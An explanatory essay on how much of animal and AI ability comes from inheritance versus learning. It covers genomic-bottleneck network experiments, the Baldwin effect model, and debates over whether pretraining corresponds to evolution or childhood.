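*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, which is strong evidence that the difference is inherited.

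Selection can favour such abilities because animals born with them are more likely to survive infancy and can breed sooner. If two species end up equally capable, but one has 98% of its adult ability at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to better adult performance, for example where conditions change too fast for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

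Most abilities are partly innate and partly learned. When young rats first explore outside the nest, some of their brain cells immediately start to respond to particular places. The rats are born with the tendency to form this kind of map, but they have to learn what goes on it. Zador therefore thinks that training a neural network corresponds to both evolution and learning, and that supervised learning could just as well be called "supervised evolution".

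He is less convincing when he suggests that a small genome might be an advantage. His evidence is that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been bigger. But much of the extra DNA in lungfish is repetitive, so it is weak evidence of how much design information a genome can carry. He also predicted that only a machine built much like a brain could match human abilities. Transformers have since acquired many abilities in language and reasoning that he thought were far off, although their design draws little on the brain's wiring.

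### Passing a network through a small "genome"

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much skill can pass through the bottleneck. They used a small network as a genome to generate the weights of a larger one. In the simplest case, each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so about two thousand numbers can generate more than 600,000 weights.

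In each round, the large network trained briefly on its task, and the small network was then adjusted to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. This imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds on handwritten digits, the small network could generate a large one that recognised most digits before any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after ordinary training |
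|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights scores 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell back to 10%, so the skill depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their sizes. Networks for two video games performed almost as well as fully trained ones when compressed several hundredfold, and in one game when compressed about 3,500-fold.

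To the researchers' surprise, networks that inherited their weights did not learn faster. On photographs, they started ahead but then improved at the same rate as networks that had reached the same accuracy from random weights. An inherited head start can explain why a newborn already does some things well, but not why a ten-year-old needs so few examples to learn something new. The experiment leaves open whether evolution could also have produced faster learning, because the small genome passed on only weights and no learning rules.

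Inheritance helped with some new tasks. A network that had inherited skill with photographs learned to read house numbers in one pass through the data instead of about 20. Copying all the weights directly worked equally well, but the genome used 92 times fewer numbers. When networks inherited only the first layer, the genome did better than the direct copy, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Inheriting skill with digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing types.

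Compression also removed some bad habits. A simulated cheetah trained in the usual way often learned to slide along on its back, while one with compressed weights ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. However, the compression factor was only 4.9. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that training through a small genome could match direct training on two simple memory tasks while producing far more compressible weights.

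These experiments show that a short description can encode a lot of skill, but they fall well short of the 17,000- to 600,000-fold compression a human brain would need. They also make the outer loop much easier than it is in nature. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradients for both loops, and each generation's trained weights directly shaped the next genome. Animals can't write what they learn into their genes this way, as the researchers acknowledge. Development is also partly random, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version in which the genome gives a range of likely values for each weight instead of a fixed one.

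### Structure before experience

Some useful structure may need hardly any information. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner showed pictures to dozens of untrained networks and compared their responses with brain activity in people and monkeys. According to SciTechDaily, making transformers and fully connected networks larger changed little. Enlarging convolutional networks, in which each unit looks at a small patch of the image and all patches share the same weights, made their responses more like the brain's. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that these untrained convolutional networks came very close to classic trained networks.

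Bonner concludes that the right blueprint could greatly speed up learning. That is plausible, but the experiment measured resemblance to brain activity, not skill, and an untrained network can't tell a cat from a car. The resemblance may also be limited to the first stages of vision. In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) found that convolutional networks with random weights predict activity well in early visual cortex but not in late.

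*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better network architectures. The resulting networks resembled the brain more closely than trained image classifiers did, even though their weights were still random. But the algorithm used brain recordings to select for this resemblance, whereas natural evolution had no finished brain to copy.

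Flies seem to inherit both the design of their visual system and its connections. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes this system as almost literally a convolutional network and notes that raising flies in darkness has little effect on it.

In mammals and birds, part of what looks innate may be learned before birth or hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes have seen anything. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, trained small transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves, using settings based on chicks. The networks learned to represent images similarly if they occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other, and differently otherwise.

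During training, the transformers developed three features that neuroscientists find in newborn visual systems, none of which they had at the start. Their early layers distinguished lines at different angles, their later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and each layer responded to larger areas of the image than the one before. The researchers argue that a general learner can therefore develop this organisation without genes that specify it. Their result shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that brains do it this way. Genes would still have to build the learner and the retina that produces the waves, but those instructions could be short, so evolution may have saved space in the genome by giving animals a way to generate their own training data.

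### How learning can guide evolution

An animal can't genetically pass on what it has learned, but its ability to learn can still affect which genes spread. This is known as the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple model of it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each organism in the model has 20 genes, and each gene controls one connection in its brain. Only one combination of settings helps the organism, and 19 correct connections are no better than none. If every gene fixes its connection as either present or absent, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, so a random genome has about a one in a million chance of being correct. A population of 1,000 would need about a thousand generations of random genomes to produce the correct one. The population would then probably lose it, because a mate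 would have the wrong setting for about half of the genes. If each child takes every gene from either parent at random, only about one in a thousand would inherit all 20 correct settings.

Hinton and Nowlan added a third kind of gene, which leaves its connection open to learning. At the start, each gene has a 25% chance of being fixed correctly, a 25% chance of being fixed wrongly and a 50% chance of being open. An organism gets 1,000 learning trials, and in each one it tries a random setting of its open connections. It can succeed only if none of its genes is fixed wrongly, and the chance of that is

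$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$$

About three of the 1,000 organisms in the first generation therefore have a chance of learning the answer. Each typically has about 13 open genes, so most of them will still fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 43%.

The sooner an organism finds the answer, the more offspring it has. Its fitness is $1 + 19n/1000$, where $n$ is the number of trials it has left after succeeding.

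| Open genes, with the rest correct | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 14 | 6% | 1.6 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |

Without learning, an organism gains nothing until all 20 genes are right. If it can learn, each extra gene that is fixed correctly halves the number of combinations left to try, so selection can favour partial solutions. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the wrong genes almost disappeared within a few dozen generations. Many genes stayed open to learning, though, because an organism with only a few open genes finds the answer so quickly that fixing another hardly helps.

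Learning speeds up the search in this model because a learning trial takes much less time than a life. At ten seconds per trial, 1,000 trials take less than three hours. Learning doesn't reduce the total number of trials, however. A thousand organisms with 1,000 trials each make a million attempts per generation, about as many as there are combinations.

The model is simpler than nature in ways that favour this result. An organism always recognises the right answer when it finds it, and the answer stays the same for every generation. Learning has no drawback except the time it takes. Most importantly, each gene controls exactly one connection, so selection can easily make innate what organisms used to learn. A real genome mostly specifies rules, and there may be no small genetic change that produces the same wiring as a learned skill. The model shows that learning can help evolution find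 something it would otherwise miss, but not how often this has happened.

Evolution and childhood are hard to compare as separate processes because, for an animal that learns, a single evolutionary trial includes everything the animal learns during its life.

### What pretraining corresponds to

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described pretraining as a crude kind of evolution. A zebra can run soon after birth, too soon to have learned how from scratch by reinforcement. Developers can't rerun evolution to give a model a similar start, so they have it imitate internet text until it is capable enough for reinforcement learning to work. Karpathy also distinguished the knowledge a model gains in pretraining from the general ways of solving problems it learns there, and suggested that models might be better off with less of the knowledge.

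Patel's main objection to this view, in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that the genome is too small to hold the parameters that evolution supposedly pretrained. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which counts a full byte for each base pair. Two bits per base pair are enough, so the genome fits in 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument. At one byte per parameter, the five trillion parameters he attributes to frontier models would fill about 6,700 human genomes of that size.

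This means we can't be born with anything like the contents of a frontier model, but we could still inherit a smaller set of skills. At two bytes each, 75 megabytes would hold 37 million weights, and Shuvaev and colleagues showed that a few thousand numbers can stand in for hundreds of thousands of weights. Karpathy's comparison therefore works better for general abilities than for facts. Nobody is born knowing the capital of France, but a model has to learn it from the same text it uses to learn to reason.

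Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data after pretraining, since an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is a good objection when developers teach a skill by changing the model's weights. It is weaker for what a model can learn from its context, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn most levels of unfamiliar games.

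Patel himself thinks evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings that govern training, such as the size of each update, and a loss function defines what the learner tries to improve. In his view, the equivalent of training a model's weights then happens within a lifetime. He credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with arguing that the loss functions were the more important discovery. This is consistent with the storage limit, because a short instruction like "look at faces" can influence years of learning. But that mostly shows the idea is possible, and neuroscientists haven't yet identified most of the loss functions it requires.

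The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar comparison in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He compares the genome to the code for a training run, evolution to the work of designing that code, and a lifetime of learning, including childhood, to the run itself. He thinks that more than nine tenths of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while older regions such as the brainstem and hypothalamus supply innate drives.

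Byrnes was writing mainly about a future AI that learns like a brain, and he doesn't think language models do. A model that has learned to predict what people write will write the same way, whereas a child who hears a dog bark thousands of times learns to expect barking but doesn't start to bark. Pretraining therefore passes on behaviour more directly than most of childhood does.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in 2026 that pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and human learning. People are born with expectations from evolution, whereas a model starts from random weights and has to use some of its data to catch up. He similarly placed in-context learning between long-term human learning and learning on the spot. The pretraining comparison explains why a model might need more text than a child without being a worse learner, but it includes no estimate of how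 much more, so it would be hard to contradict with any particular measurement.

Dupoux and colleagues agree that no animal starts from random weights, but they see the counterpart of evolution in ordinary research rather than in pretraining. Research teams try out designs, publish them and build on one another's results. Dupoux and colleagues want to automate this process with an outer loop that adjusts a machine's starting state and learning rules according to how well it does over a whole simulated life.

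The difficulty is that each simulated life then provides only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of experiences. If each life took 42 hours, the time it took to train a Princeton network, a thousand generations would take 4.8 years. A thousand chips could run a million lives in that time. More chips would allow more lives per generation but would not shorten the generations.

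Much of this disagreement is about which similarity to use. Amodei's answer is reasonable as a description of what the weights contain after pretraining, which is partly what a person gets from evolution and partly what she learns in childhood or at school. Byrnes and Dupoux and colleagues have the better match for how each process works, because a training run turns one fixed design into one trained learner, as a childhood does, and the design changes only between runs. Matching the processes is more useful for comparing speeds, because it compares serial steps of the same kind.

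### The human work behind a model

On that matching, we should compare a three-month training run with an eighteen-year childhood, and the history of machine learning research with a billion years of evolution. If we date that history from Turing's paper in 1950, it has lasted 76 years. Evolution took about 13 million times as long, rather than the four billion times in the first table.

Machine learning research also depends on evolution, because every researcher has a human brain and some designs came from studying animals. For example, research in the 1960s on the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, so engineers could borrow an evolved arrangement that they might otherwise have had to search for.

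The text is an even larger inheritance. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens are about 25 trillion words. At 1,000 words an hour, people would need 25 billion hours to write them, or about 12 million working years of 2,000 hours each. Some of the text is duplicated or written by machines, so the true figure is probably lower, though still very large.

Much of that writing also records the results of other trials. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, a disease that had been killing sailors for centuries, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. A model can learn from one sentence that citrus fruit cures scurvy, without anyone falling ill again. People tend to write down and copy what worked, so the text has already been through a long selection.

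| | A child | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent learning | 18 years | 3 months |
| Starting point | an evolved brain | random weights in a design from 76 years of research |
| Source of experience | the senses, other people, and a culture thousands of years old | text from the same culture |
| Depends on a billion years of evolution | directly | through the people who wrote the text and designed the model |

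Children inherit culture too, so a fair comparison has to count it for both children and models. But children seem to depend on it less for the basics. From the late 1970s, schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no shared language, and within a generation the pupils had developed a full sign language that nobody had taught them. Neural networks that have to cooperate can invent simple codes, but they haven't produced anything comparable without training on human language. A language model has to get from text something like whatever those children inherited through evolution.

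This inheritance undermines the claim that AI has outpaced evolution, if that means doing the same job in less time. Evolution began without brains, language or anyone who wanted to build an intelligent system, while a training run starts with the products of all three.

Programs that learn without human examples are better evidence, though only for narrow tasks. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but people still supplied the rules, the search method and the network's design. Avida began with much less, and the most complex task its programs evolved to do was comparing two strings of binary digits.

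Machine learning could still be faster than evolution with human help. Turing hoped an intelligent experimenter could beat evolution, so his comparison already included human intelligence. Developers also don't have to recreate a model's inheritance each time, because they can use the same text for every new model and build each new design on the last. Zador, who thinks evolution needed data from the lives of quadrillions of animals, also accepts that an artificial version of evolution might be much faster.
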